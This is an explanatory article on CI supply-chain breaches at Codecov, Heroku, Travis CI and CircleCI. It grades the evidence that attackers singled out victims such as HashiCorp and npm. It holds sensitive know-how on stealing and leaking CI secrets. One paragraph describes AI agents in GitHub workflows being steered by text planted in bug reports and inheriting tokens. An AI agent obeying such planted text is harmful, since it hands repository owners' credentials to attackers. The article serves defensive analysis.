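# How attackers single out high-value victims after mass breaches of software build services

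## What build services hold, and how to tell a chosen victim from an incidental one

Continuous integration (CI) is the automatic building and testing of software each time its code changes. To do this, a CI service fetches private code, uploads finished programs and sometimes starts servers. Its customers therefore give it passwords, tokens and keys, which are called CI secrets. Thousands of organisations may use the same CI service, or the same tool inside one, so an attacker who breaks into it can reach the secrets of many of them at once. A mass breach of this kind happened in 2021 at Codecov, a company whose tool measures how much of a program its tests cover, and more followed, up to late 2026.

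After a breach, some attackers try every secret they collected. Others practise selective exploitation, putting extra effort into a few of the exposed organisations. The *Supply Chain Compromise* entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques covers this pattern. Attackers may aim at particular victims from the start, or they may spread a tampered tool widely and pursue only some of the organisations it reaches. An organisation is a chosen victim if there is evidence that the attacker picked it out, and an incidental victim if the breach reached it only because it used the compromised tool or service. An incidental victim can replace its secrets and probably move on, while a chosen one should expect the same attackers to try another way in.

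### One code change, from trigger to log

GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, runs a CI service called GitHub Actions. A workflow is a text file that tells GitHub what to run and when. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) reprints a small one that shows most of the parts. It comes from Excalidraw, an open-source drawing tool, and measures how large the program becomes with a proposed change.

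The run starts with a trigger, here a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code into the main version. Any stranger can open one on a public project, but according to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, a job that starts from a stranger's copy of the code under the ordinary pull-request trigger gets read-only permissions and no secrets. A similar trigger, pull_request_target, lacks that protection, and GitHub plans to block it by default in all public repositories from 2 December 2026.

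GitHub then assigns the job to a runner, the machine that does the work. With one low-cost exception, GitHub supplies a new virtual machine for each job and discards it afterwards. According to GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources*, jobs on the Linux and Mac machines can use full administrator rights without a password, and the Windows machines run as administrator from the start. Organisations can also supply their own machines, which may be reused between jobs, so a malicious job can leave something behind for later ones.

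Next the runner fetches tools. Excalidraw's job loads two GitHub Actions, which are reusable pieces of automation that a workflow can call. GitHub maintains one of them. The other, which does the measuring, belongs to an outside account, and the workflow loads it by the tag "v1". A tag is a label that whoever controls the tool's repository can move to different code. Every workflow that uses "v1" will then load the new code on its next run, even if the workflow itself hasn't changed. A workflow can instead specify an exact version of the code by its commit hash, a unique identifier. This helps, but in a roadmap for the service, GitHub (2026) concedes that pinning tools this way is hard to manage at scale and that tools can load further tools that the customer can't see.

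The measuring tool also receives a secret, a temporary token for Excalidraw's own repository. Workflows that release software usually need more secrets. GitHub lets an organisation store up to 1,000 for its repositories to share. A single workflow can access at most 300, with up to 100 each from the organisation, the repository and what GitHub calls environments, such as a live website. The owner can require a person to approve each job before it receives environment secrets.

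Last, the run leaves a log, which GitHub keeps for 90 days by default. GitHub redacts secrets in the log mostly by searching for their exact text, so a re-encoded secret can remain visible. Anyone logged in to GitHub can read the logs of a public repository, according to GitHub's *Using workflow run logs*. A thief who gets a re-encoded secret into a public log can therefore retrieve it later, and so can anyone else who notices it.

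### Why one bad tool is enough

All the steps of a job share a machine, a file system and administrator rights. Any secret that a step uses to log in must also be on that machine in usable form. A tampered tool can therefore access a secret that the workflow's author meant for another step. Separate jobs in one workflow can also interfere with each other, for instance by leaving files that a later job will process.

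In one run, the tool can collect at least the secrets that the workflow names, plus the job's own token. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if its author explicitly included it. Another page of GitHub's documentation adds that the runner scrubs from memory any secret that the workflow and its actions do not reference. GitHub's *Secure use* makes the broader claim that one compromised action would have access to every secret configured on the repository, but the narrower account is the better guide to a single run. Anyone with write access to a repository can read all of its secrets, so if the attacker steals a developer's personal token, they may get the rest too.

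Getting the secrets out has been easy too. As of March 2026, GitHub placed no limits on where its runners could send data. In its roadmap, GitHub promised a public preview within six to nine months of a firewall that would sit outside the runner's virtual machine, so that even an attacker with full control of the runner could not alter it. It also promised to let owners tie a secret to one workflow or branch, with a preview in three to six months. The firewall would do little to stop secrets from leaking through public logs, because runners send those logs to GitHub itself.

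Some workflows now include an AI agent that sorts bug reports or reviews code. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that this agent may inherit the job's tokens and outside credentials. An attacker may not have to tamper with anything, since text in a bug report can steer an agent that reads it. Wang and colleagues scanned 13,392 workflows with AI components and confirmed 496 flaws of this type as exploitable, assuming the attacker is an outsider or a contributor with few privileges.

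### What each secret opens

Repository tokens vary most in how much they open and for how long. The temporary token that GitHub creates for each job works on one repository and expires when the job finishes, although an automated attack can use it in a fraction of a second. A deploy key also opens one repository, but it does not expire with the job. A classic personal access token opens every repository its owner can reach, in every organisation the owner belongs to, and GitHub tells customers never to put one in a workflow. A report that an attacker stole a GitHub token can therefore mean access to one project for a few minutes or access to the private code of several companies.

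A cloud key lets a job act on rented servers and storage. NSA and CISA's *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023) gives databases and codebases as examples of what pipeline secrets unlock. What a key opens depends on the permissions its owner attached, which outsiders rarely know. Many cloud providers can issue a credential for a single run, so the CI service doesn't have to store a permanent key. A thief can still use such a credential, but only for a short time.

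A package-publishing token lets its holder release a new version of a package under the publisher's name. Everyone who installs that version runs the holder's code, so a breach of one publisher can spread to many other victims. MITRE lists several worms, including Shai-Hulud and CanisterWorm, that spread by publishing infected packages.

A signing key is a private key that proves a program or file comes from its stated publisher. Attackers have exploited that proof even without having the key. In 2017 an official release of CCleaner, a clean-up utility for Windows, carried malware under a genuine signature, and MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020) records that the hacking group APT41 also inserted code into legitimate signed files. Those attackers had to break into a publisher's production process. Someone with the key itself, such as the HashiCorp signing key that the Codecov breach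 exposed, could sign a malicious program anywhere and would then only need a way to deliver it. A signing key also takes longer to replace than a password, because everyone who trusted the old key has to learn to reject it.

Given this list, it makes sense that the *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a volunteer foundation for software security, rates a CI pipeline as potentially more critical than the source code it processes.

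### Two routes to a mass breach

An attacker can tamper with a tool that customers run. Fares and colleagues report that in March 2026 someone moved the "v5" tag of an action from the security vendor Xygeni, which gave the attacker remote control of the runners of repositories that used "v5". The attackers in the tj-actions breach of March 2025 also tampered with a shared tool, targeting Coinbase first and then everyone else who used it.

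The attacker can also steal the tokens that a service stores for its customers. A CI service keeps these tokens between runs because a job may start at any hour. The attacker needs only a way into the service; no customer has to run malicious code. According to NSA and CISA, attackers with a developer's stolen credentials typically go after accounts at CI services, accounts for code repositories, and administrator accounts on the servers that host the repositories.

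Tampered code and stolen tokens leave different evidence of whether an attacker chose a particular victim. Tampered code runs when customers build their software, so it affects anyone who does so before someone notices the tampering. But investigators can often recover the code and see what it was written to look for. Stolen tokens come as a collection, perhaps with customers' names attached, and the attacker can take time to look through it. In that case there may be no revealing code, and the evidence is in the login records of the systems the tokens open.

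### Exposed, used and misused

Companies tend to describe all of this as "affected", a word too broad to distinguish victims the attacker chose from incidental ones. Here, a secret is exposed if the attacker could have read it, used if the attacker logged in with it, and misused if the attacker did damage with it.

Suppose Larkfield, an invented firm, makes booking software for dentists. On Tuesday its CI job loads a tampered tool while the job has access to a key to the firm's cloud storage. The key is now exposed, even if nobody ever looks at it. On Thursday somebody logs in with the key and lists the storage folders, so the key has been used. On Friday the same person copies the patients' records, which is misuse.

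Larkfield could establish the exposure from the date of its build, but it would need the cloud provider's records to confirm the login. To confirm the copying, it would need records detailed enough to show which files were taken. If it never turned on that detailed logging, it could truthfully say it has no evidence of misuse even if files were copied. Thursday's login would not prove that anyone had singled out Larkfield, because thieves can run a script that tests every victim's stolen keys to see which still work.

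### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that an attacker singled out a victim falls into roughly four grades, strongest first. Like the three terms above, these grades are a working scale, not an industry standard.

1. The attack code names the victim.
2. Logs show that the attacker listed organisations and then picked some.
3. An investigator states that the attacker chose the victim.
4. A famous name appears among the victims.

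A victim's name in the malicious code is unlikely to be there by accident. If a tampered tool checks which repository it is running in and acts only in a certain one, someone wrote that name into the code before the victim's job ran. It still matters what the code does with the name, since a list of names could also mark organisations to skip. Even when the name marks a target, it proves only intent, because the attack may have failed and the victim may have lost nothing.

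Logs can be nearly as good evidence, but only if they show that the attacker could have entered other organisations and passed them over. If an attacker lists forty organisations and downloads code from all forty, or a worm republishes every package it can reach, no victim was chosen over another. Even when the logs do show a choice, they may not show the reason for it. The attacker may have wanted a particular company, or may have taken whichever accounts held the most private code.

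The weight of an investigator's statement depends on who makes it and what evidence supports it. Incident responders often see records that nobody will publish, so a claim they make without explanation may rest on very good logs, or it may be a guess from the pattern of victims. A breached service would like its customers to hear that the attacker wanted only a few of them, and a victim may rather blame a determined attacker than its own careless configuration. A statement that describes the underlying records deserves more weight than one that gives only the conclusion, and if the records are published, the evidence moves up a grade.

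A famous name among the victims is, on its own, very little evidence that the attacker chose it. If a tool has 20,000 customers and 50 of them are household names, tampering with it exposes all 50, even if the attacker has never heard of them. Misuse of the exposed access would be better evidence. If the attacker picked ten customers at random and damaged only those, the chance of hitting at least one household name would be about 2.5 per cent, so finding one among the ten would be some evidence of choice. But this works only if all ten victims are known. Famous companies publish statements and journalists look for them, whereas a firm that makes software for dentists may never find out that it was a victim. Large companies also run more builds a day, so they are more likely to be caught by a tool that was compromised for only a few hours.

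## Codecov, 2021: stolen secrets and the exposed HashiCorp signing key

In early 2021, Codecov collected test reports through the Bash Uploader, a script that ran inside customers' CI jobs. These jobs commonly downloaded a fresh copy of the script from Codecov's website and ran it immediately, so anyone who changed the script on the website could run code in all of those jobs.

### From a leftover key to a tampered script

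The attacker got this ability from a key that Codecov had published by mistake. Codecov distributed a self-hosted version of its service as a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. An image consists of layers, and anyone who downloads it can often recover a file from an early layer even if a later layer deletes it. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), the key was in an intermediate layer and gave access to the company's Google Cloud storage. The attacker extracted it and used it to alter the Bash Uploader stored there, so customers received the altered script from Codecov itself.

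The tampering began on 31 January 2021 and was intermittent. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) counts 108 separate periods before 1 April in which the website served the malicious version. The security company Rapid7, itself a victim, later used internet scan data to trace the servers that received the stolen secrets. Rapid7's *Securing the Supply Chain* dates the first server to about 1 February. That server redirected visitors to Codecov's own site so that it would look harmless. The redirect was gone by 22 February, presumably because the server's owner had noticed it. A replacement that imitated Codecov's hosting more closely appeared around 7 March and was last seen in Rapid7's data on 1 April.

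On 1 April, a customer found that the checksum of the downloaded script did not match the one Codecov had posted on GitHub. A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. Customers could always have made this check, but Codecov later admitted that it hadn't properly documented how. Codecov repaired the script that day and told customers about the breach on 15 April. It attributed the two-week delay to the complexity of the investigation and was also coordinating with federal law enforcement.

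Repairing the script did not protect the secrets that had already been stolen. Coalition's *Incident report in response to the recent Codecov breach* dates the copying of that cyber insurer's code to 12 April, three days before Codecov notified customers. Mercari (2021), a Japanese online marketplace, found several unauthorised visits to its GitHub account starting on 31 January, then a concentrated run from 13 to 18 April. These dates suggest that the attackers turned to the secrets they had already collected after losing their supply of new ones. That inference rests on only two companies, though, and the earlier visits to Mercari's account show that the attackers had started using stolen secrets before April.

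### What the script sent out, and how many customers it reached

The attacker added one line to the script. That line sent out the address of the repository that the job was building and every environment variable in the job. Environment variables are named values that a job makes available to the programs it runs, and many CI jobs use them to pass passwords and keys.

The added line did no filtering. Codecov is confident that nobody made any other change to the script, so no version of it checked for a particular company. This case therefore lacks the strongest grade of evidence, a victim's name in the attack code. But the repository address normally includes the name of the account that owns the code, so the attackers received secrets already labelled by organisation and could have sorted them in minutes if they wanted only certain companies.

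News reports often put the number of customers at 29,000. SecurityWeek's *Twilio, HashiCorp Among Codecov Supply Chain Hack Victims* traces the figure to a since-deleted page on Codecov's website, where the company claimed that more than 29,000 companies relied on its products. That is a marketing count of customers, and the number that lost a secret must be much smaller. A customer was at risk only if one of its jobs fetched the script from Codecov's website during one of the 108 windows, ran it without comparing checksums, and had a secret in its environment at the time. Customers who hosted Codecov themselves mostly fetched the script from their own installation. Some others used uploaders that outside contributors had written, such as the one for Ruby, and those did not include the altered script.

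Even the customers Codecov notified did not all have something to lose. In *Codecov Bash uploader security notice*, a discussion on the Julia programming language's forum, a participant explained that the average public Julia project had only one secret in its workflow, and that it belonged to a separate documentation job where Codecov's tool did not run. The software company WSO2 used Codecov only on certain public repositories. It replaced its credentials anyway and found no evidence of compromise, according to its *Codecov supply chain breach*.

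Another victim, Confluent, which sells software for moving data between systems, said more than 1,000 Codecov customers were affected. It gave no source, but the figure looks more plausible than 29,000.

The upper bound of 29,000 may also be too low. Coalition had already stopped using Codecov when the breach became public, but GitHub warned it that the breach might have exposed a read-only token that Codecov had used to access Coalition's code. It is unclear how the attackers could have obtained this token, since the script took secrets from customers' jobs and Codecov reports no other intrusion into its own systems. An old job that nobody had switched off would explain it. A count of companies may also leave out open-source projects that used the script.

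### The investigators' claim of extra effort

In the week after the disclosure, Reuters published the only direct claim that the attackers had favoured some victims. Its report, *Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites*, cites unnamed investigators who said that the attackers had gained restricted access to hundreds of customers' networks. Two retellings give more of the investigators' account. The investigators said that the attackers had automated the copying of credentials and, as Afifi-Sabet's *Rapid7 says its source code was accessed after CodeCov hack* puts it, the raiding of further resources. One investigator added that the attackers had put extra effort into getting inside other makers of development software and companies that supply technology services to many customers. Sharma's *Codecov hackers infiltrate hundreds of customer networks* reports that the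 investigator named IBM as an example.

This describes selective exploitation, but it is a fairly weak example of the third grade of evidence, an investigator's statement, because the investigator is anonymous and doesn't describe any records. The investigator's employer is also uncertain. Sharma places the investigators in the FBI's San Francisco office, but Reuters calls them only "investigators", and an FBI spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive (2021) that the bureau would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

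"Extra effort" could mean that someone saw the attackers go back to certain companies manually after the automated pass. It could also be an impression from a list of victims. In that case I would discount it heavily, because every Codecov customer writes software, so even a random sample of them would include plenty of toolmakers and technology suppliers.

The investigator may have had more evidence than a list. By 29 April Codecov had obtained a partial set of the stolen variables and evidence of how the attackers may have used them. It was also working with the company that hosted the receiving server to preserve the server for examination. Records that could show whether the attackers singled out particular victims therefore existed, and people close to the case had seen at least some of them, but none are public.

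IBM told Cybersecurity Dive that it was investigating and that "so far" it had found "no modifications of code involving clients or IBM". This is consistent with the investigator's account, because a thief who logs in and copies a repository modifies nothing. Several companies that later confirmed intrusions also reported that their code was unchanged. Sharma points out that IBM's spokeswoman did not address whether the attackers had taken credentials. One anonymous investigator named IBM as a target, but there is no confirmation that anyone got in. Computer Weekly's *Codecov supply chain attack has echoes of SolarWinds* reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, another large supplier, also told Reuters it was checking its systems.

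### HashiCorp's signing key

HashiCorp sells tools for running cloud systems, including Terraform, which sets up servers from a text description of what a company wants. On 22 April, in the bulletin *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021), HashiCorp became the first company to acknowledge publicly that the breach had exposed its secrets. A small subset of its repositories used the Bash Uploader, and the environment variables in the jobs that ran it included the private GPG key HashiCorp used to sign its releases. GPG is a widely used program for encryption and digital signatures.

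HashiCorp used the key to sign a list of the checksums of every file in a release, rather than the programs themselves. According to HashiCorp's instructions, a customer verifies a download by checking the signature on the list and then comparing the file's checksum with the one listed. If both checks pass, the file should be the one HashiCorp released. But a thief with the key could sign a new list containing the checksum of a malicious program, and that program would pass both checks.

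The key gave no access to HashiCorp's download site, so a forger would still have had to break into the site, intercept a customer's download, or persuade people to download from somewhere else. This is why HashiCorp told customers to use only the official site. A similar question came up in 2026 about how much a thief could do with OpenAI's signing certificates.

The jobs that exposed HashiCorp's signing key also held several other sensitive secrets, and VentureBeat noted at the time that the company gave no details of them. If one of those secrets allowed its holder to upload releases, the attackers had what they needed to publish their own releases under HashiCorp's signature.

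Some of HashiCorp's other signatures would have made forgery harder. The breach did not affect the signing of its Mac and Windows programs, which carry separate signatures that those operating systems can check, or of its Debian and RPM packages for Linux. A forged Windows program could have matched a forged checksum list but would still have lacked HashiCorp's usual Windows signature.

HashiCorp found no evidence that anyone had misused the key or altered its code or releases. I find this more reassuring about the code and releases than about the key, because HashiCorp compared its releases with copies it knew to be good and checked logs, signatures and storage records, which should have revealed a swapped file. Use of the key is much harder to detect. A thief can sign a file on his own computer, so HashiCorp would have no record of it and would know only if a forged file turned up.

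### Why replacing the key was awkward

HashiCorp revoked the old key, declaring it invalid, and signed its existing releases again with a new one. People who check downloads by hand still need to fetch the new public key.

Replacing the key was harder for Terraform because the program checks signatures itself. Terraform relies on plug-ins called providers, each of which connects it to one cloud or service. When a user sets up a project, Terraform automatically downloads the providers and checks their signatures against a key that comes with the program. Copies already on customers' machines had only the old key. Terraform was still using the revoked key when HashiCorp announced the revocation, VentureBeat reported. HashiCorp then released patched versions on 26 April, one for each of the five release lines from 0.11 to 0.15.

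HashiCorp could not make everyone install them, so it tried to keep the old copies working. It left the old signatures in place, HashiCorp explained, and published the new ones beside them in separate files. Existing providers continued to install, but new ones carried only the new signature, and what happened then depended on the version:

- Unpatched copies of 0.11 could stop with an error if the user had not fixed the provider version.
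- For most unpatched copies of 0.12, HashiCorp's registry left out the new releases and offered the last one that the copy could verify.
- Unpatched copies from 0.13 onwards labelled HashiCorp's own providers as "self-signed", as if the company had not made them.

An unpatched copy could therefore reject genuine new software from HashiCorp while still accepting anything signed with the old key, including a forgery if someone managed to deliver one. Revocation protected only the customers who upgraded. Providers from outside developers were not affected, because those developers sign with their own keys.

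A year later, HashiCorp took the last step, moving from an interim signing key to the long-term one it had generated during its response to Codecov (*HCSEC-2022-11*, 2022). Customers did not have to do anything this time, because both keys belonged to the same public key.

### What the other victims lost

Most of the companies that published their own account of the breach had source code stolen. Twilio, whose service lets programs send texts and make calls, used the Bash Uploader in a small number of projects, none of them critical to its product. After the disclosure, it replaced its exposed credentials and checked, as best it could, that nobody had abused them. But on 22 April GitHub told Twilio that the attackers had used a Twilio user's token to clone (copy in full) a set of repositories before Codecov had notified anyone at Twilio. GitHub sent a similar warning to Coalition the same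 day and to Mercari a day later. A victim's early statement that it has found no misuse therefore deserves some caution, even when the victim is a competent technology company.

Rapid7 used the script on one CI server, which built internal tools for its service that monitors customers' networks for intruders (Rapid7, 2021). No product code went through that server. The attackers still accessed a small subset of the repositories for those tools, which contained internal credentials and security-alert data about some customers. An outside forensics firm validated the findings.

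The code stolen from Mercari contained personal records, although company rules forbade storing them there. They included 17,085 records of payments to sellers from 2013 and 2014, with bank account numbers, and 2,615 records about employees. The code also contained more credentials, so the first stolen credential could have led to others. Mercari began replacing its exposed credentials on 16 April, but the attackers' visits continued until the 18th, which suggests that this can take a large company days even when it starts promptly.

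The table adds Kopia, an open-source backup program whose maintainers published their own notice.

| Organisation | Signing key | Source code | Other data and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| HashiCorp | Exposed, no evidence of use | No evidence of tampering | Other CI secrets potentially exposed |
| Twilio | None mentioned | Attackers cloned some repositories | GitHub user token; a few customers' email addresses |
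| Rapid7 | None mentioned | Attackers accessed some internal tools | Internal credentials; alert data on some customers |
| Confluent | Replaced as a precaution | Attackers had read-only access to private repositories | References to some customers and related documents |
| Mercari | None mentioned | Attackers accessed part of it | Internal credentials; about 27,900 personal records |
| Coalition | None mentioned | Attackers cloned some repositories | Read-only GitHub token |
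| Kopia | Possibly exposed, replaced | No sign of tampering | Other credentials replaced as a precaution |
| WSO2 | None mentioned | No evidence of compromise | Credentials and tokens replaced |

The attackers also accessed source code at the project-management company monday.com, which disclosed this in a filing for its stock-market listing. TechRadar reported that the copy they accessed was read-only.

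The statements from HashiCorp, Confluent and Kopia are evidence that the Codecov breach exposed signing keys at HashiCorp and perhaps at Kopia. Confluent replaced a GPG key but had no indication that anyone had compromised it. Kopia's maintainers replaced a GPG key and a Mac signing certificate because the affected script ran in their build process and might have let an attacker impersonate them. They kept their Windows key because it was in a hardware device that the CI job could not read. None of the three reported a forged signature. People sometimes say that several companies lost signing keys in the breach, probably because replacement announcements look much the same whether a company knows that a key was exposed or is only being careful.

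### Was HashiCorp chosen?

HashiCorp closely fits the anonymous investigator's description. It makes development software that many companies run, and a thief with its signing key would have part of what they needed to reach those companies. That suggests, but does not prove, that the attackers broke into Codecov to get the key.

The exposure of HashiCorp's signing key doesn't show that the attackers singled out the company. The altered script took every environment variable from every job that ran it, and HashiCorp's jobs supplied the key as an environment variable. The script would have taken a hobby project's key in the same way. Showing that the attackers had picked HashiCorp would require evidence of what they did with the key afterwards, such as a forged release or records of them searching the stolen data for the company's name. No such evidence is public. HashiCorp revoked the key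 almost twelve weeks after the tampering began, and an attacker who had wanted it from the start might have been expected to use it in that time. I would not put much weight on the lack of a known forgery, since a forger could have aimed a single file at a single customer without anyone else seeing it. But as far as the public evidence shows, HashiCorp was an incidental victim.

The other known victims are too few and too varied to show whether the attackers preferred technology suppliers. Twilio, Rapid7 and Confluent fit that description, an online marketplace does not, and an insurer that also sells security services fits it only partly. In mid-May 2021 The Record counted only four companies that had publicly admitted any impact, compared with the hundreds of networks Reuters reported. That count omitted Coalition, but even a dozen names would be a small sample, and security and software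 companies may be more willing than most to disclose that they were affected.

Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Codecov said it could not determine conclusively who was responsible, and CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021) refers only to a malicious threat actor. As of October 2026, there appear to have been no arrests, charges or official attribution. A trial might have made the server records public, and those records are probably the best remaining way to check what the investigator told Reuters.

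## Heroku, Travis CI and CircleCI, 2022–2023: choosing among stored customer tokens

The records that might show whether the Codecov attackers favoured some victims are still private, but a year after that breach GitHub described similar records from another. In April 2022 an attacker stole tokens belonging to customers of Heroku and the CI service Travis CI, and used them to log in to GitHub. Heroku, owned by the software company Salesforce, runs customers' programs on its servers and also offers CI. When a customer connected a GitHub account to either service, the service stored an OAuth token, which let it act on GitHub as that user without a password.

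According to Heroku's *April 2022 Incident Review* (2022), the attacker got into a database and downloaded the tokens on 7 April. The attacker was listing customers' repositories by 8 April and copying code by 9 April.

### Five steps in GitHub's logs

In an update of 27 April to GitHub's *Security alert* (2022), the company set out what the attacker had done on its site:

1. The attacker logged in with a stolen token.
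2. For most people who had connected one of the affected applications, the attacker listed all the organisations the person belonged to.
3. The attacker chose targets from those organisations.
4. The attacker listed the private repositories of the accounts that looked interesting.
5. The attacker copied some of those repositories.

The second step, checking which organisations each user belonged to, suggests that the attacker was choosing targets. An attacker who wanted everything could have skipped it and used the same token to list the user's repositories. In many cases this attacker stopped after checking the organisations, although the token would presumably have worked for listing repositories too.

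GitHub notified customers in groups that matched the same narrowing. By 18 April it had notified the known victims whose code the attacker had downloaded, and by 22 April those whose repositories the attacker had listed but not downloaded. On 27 April it was sending the last notices, to people who had connected either service. GitHub said "dozens" of organisations had code downloaded but gave no totals for the other groups, so outsiders can't work out what share the attacker passed over.

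GitHub inferred the third step, the choice of targets, from the gap between the second and fourth, because logs don't record decisions. It words this cautiously, saying that the pattern "suggests" selection and that it "believes" the attacks were highly targeted. A script with a crude rule, such as skipping anyone who belonged to no organisation, would leave a similar gap, as would an attacker who was still working down the list when the tokens stopped working. GitHub revoked the tokens for its own organisations on 13 April, and Heroku's customers learned of the theft on 15 April. But an interruption wouldn't explain why the attacker listed organisations first.

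This is the second grade of evidence, logs that show the attacker listing organisations and then picking among them, but GitHub only described its logs and did not publish them. It also never said what made an organisation interesting to the attacker. GitHub suspected that the attacker was searching the copied code for secrets that would give access to other systems, and that is what happened at npm.

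### From npm's code to npm's cloud storage

npm, which GitHub owns, is the registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages of ready-made code. Using a token from one of the two services (GitHub did not say which), the attacker copied a set of npm's private repositories. Some of them contained keys to npm's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In April GitHub only believed that the attacker had found a key this way. GitHub's *npm security update* (2022), published on 26 May, states it as a finding.

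GitHub's security team discovered the campaign because it noticed someone using the AWS key on 12 April. It found the wider theft of tokens on the evening of the 13th. If the attacker had only copied code, GitHub might have taken much longer to notice.

From npm's cloud storage the attacker took:

- a backup from April 2021 that described every package, public and private, but did not contain the packages themselves;
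- within that backup, a 2015 archive of about 100,000 usernames, email addresses and password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords), made with weak methods that npm had not used since 2017;
- the names and version numbers of all private packages as of 10 April 2022;
- the contents of private packages belonging to two organisations.

GitHub first assessed, on 15 April, that the attacker had not accessed any user account data, but six weeks later it was resetting the passwords of 100,000 people. Twilio had a similar experience after the Codecov breach, but GitHub was much better placed to investigate because it owned both the site where the thefts began and the company that lost the data.

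GitHub also checked every version of every npm package and was confident that the attacker had not altered any or published new ones. That ruled out the worst outcome, a breach that spread to everyone who installed npm packages. It is unclear whether the attacker lacked the necessary permissions or wasn't interested.

The attacker may have made a second round of selections when copying private packages from the two organisations. The attacker had an inventory of every private package and access to the storage that held them, but took the contents of only a few. GitHub told the two organisations but did not name them publicly. The evidence of deliberate selection is weaker here than for the campaign as a whole, because the inventory dates from 10 April and GitHub detected the intrusion on 12 April, so the attacker may simply have run out of time to copy more.

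npm itself was a chosen victim if GitHub's description of the campaign is right. One further detail supports this a little. GitHub's own organisation used the affected applications too, yet GitHub found no evidence that the attacker had copied any of its private repositories other than npm's. The stolen token may not have opened the others, though.

### Where Heroku and Travis CI differ from GitHub

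Heroku's account mostly agrees with GitHub's. Heroku said the attacker had copied code from "a small number" of its customers, which is compatible with GitHub's "dozens" because GitHub counted victims across both services.

Heroku also found thefts that GitHub could not have seen. On 7 April the attacker had downloaded a second database, which held the secrets that customers had stored for Heroku's CI service and for temporary test copies of their programs. Heroku discovered this only on 16 May. The attacker had also taken customers' usernames and hashed passwords. *CircleCI's unnoticed holiday security breach* (Gergely, 2023) reprints a notice warning customers that any Heroku tokens among the stolen secrets could have given access to their Heroku accounts until 5 May. Anyone who used the stolen secrets to enter a cloud account or a database would have left no trace in GitHub's logs, so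 GitHub's count covers only victims the attacker reached through GitHub.

Heroku may itself have been a victim of an earlier breach elsewhere. The attacker got in with a token for one of Heroku's automated accounts, which they had found in an archived private repository of Heroku's code. Heroku thought the attacker had reached that repository through another company's integration but could not confirm which one. If so, an attacker with access to that company's customers either picked out Heroku, which held tokens for thousands more accounts, or found it by chance.

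Travis CI disagreed with GitHub. According to TechTarget, it first told customers on Friday 15 April that the attacker might have accessed some private customer repositories, then reversed itself on the Monday evening. The revised version, Travis CI's *SECURITY BULLETIN* (2022), says that the attacker had stolen a key from Heroku that connected Heroku's application to Travis CI's, and that this key gave no access to customers' repositories or data.

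That same Monday, GitHub notified Consensys (2022), which makes the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, that it was a victim. Consensys switched off its Travis CI connection within two hours and confirmed the breach from GitHub's logs overnight. It believed that the stolen code concerned a small number of its consulting clients and that MetaMask was unaffected. On 27 April, GitHub still attributed the thefts to tokens issued to Heroku and Travis CI.

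GitHub's version is more credible. A thief with a customer's token goes directly to GitHub, so the evidence would be in GitHub's logs rather than Travis CI's, and a named customer checked GitHub's logs and found the theft. Travis CI may still have been right about the one key it examined, and it may have found no sign of an intruder in its own systems.

### CircleCI and the customer who noticed

In December 2022, attackers broke into CircleCI, a CI service with over one million users. They got in through malware on an engineer's laptop, explored the company's systems on 19 December, and copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys on 22 December. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the attackers also took encryption keys from a running program.

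CircleCI did not notice the theft. On 29 December 2022 a customer reported suspicious activity involving a GitHub token, and the next day CircleCI learned that someone had stolen the token. It still did not know whether other customers were affected when it began replacing all customers' GitHub tokens on 31 December, which took a week. By 4 January 2023 it had worked out the extent of the theft, and that evening, California time, it told all customers to replace every secret they had stored with it.

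In its incident report of 13 January, CircleCI (2023) wrote that fewer than five customers had told it of unauthorised access to other systems as a result of the breach. It named neither the customers nor the systems. CircleCI also said it could not tell whether anyone had used a particular customer's secrets, because the logins would have happened on other companies' systems.

CircleCI's number is therefore very different from GitHub's "dozens". In 2022 most of the known activity went through GitHub, which could search its logs for every stolen token and count the victims itself, whereas CircleCI could only wait for customers to contact it.

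Press reports listed well-known CircleCI customers, including HashiCorp, the security company Snyk, and PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. Being a customer is even weaker evidence of an attacker's interest than being a victim. HashiCorp had a signing key for its Linux packages stored in or connected to CircleCI, less than two years after Codecov had exposed another of its keys. HashiCorp (2023) found no unauthorised access to its systems. Its second appearance probably reflects how many CI services a large software company uses more than anyone's interest in HashiCorp. Datadog (2023), which sells software for monitoring servers, had stored an old signing key and its passphrase with CircleCI, but had no indication that the key had been leaked or misused.

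### What the decoy keys showed

Some of the best evidence of what the thieves did came from decoy keys. A decoy key looks like a genuine key to a cloud account, but it gives no access and only alerts its owner when someone tries it. No legitimate program needs it, so an alert almost certainly means someone stole it. If the owner stored it in only one place, the alert also shows where it was stolen from.

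The security engineer Daniel Hückmann had left a decoy AWS key in his CircleCI account. According to *Supply chain security incident at CircleCI* (Moisset, 2023), he received an alert on 27 December. That was five days after the theft and eight days before CircleCI told its customers. The Stack (2023) reported that decoys had also alerted other customers to thieves trying their AWS credentials.

These alerts added to CircleCI's own account, in which the company could say only that the attackers had potentially read the encrypted data. A login attempt with a decoy credential means that somebody had read at least part of that data and had used some of the stolen secrets before the new year.

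The decoys are weak evidence that the attackers chose particular victims. If anything, they suggest that the attackers were testing keys indiscriminately at this stage to see which ones worked, since a thief pursuing only a few selected companies would have had little reason to try an individual engineer's key. The testing could have been the whole operation or a way of sorting victims, much as the 2022 attacker listed organisations before choosing among them.

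Nobody has published how many decoys customers had stored with CircleCI or how many produced no alert, so it is unclear how widely the thieves tested keys. If there were thirty decoys and all of them produced alerts, the thieves had probably tried every AWS key they had, but if only three did, they were picking somehow. Customers whose decoys produced no alert had no reason to post about it.

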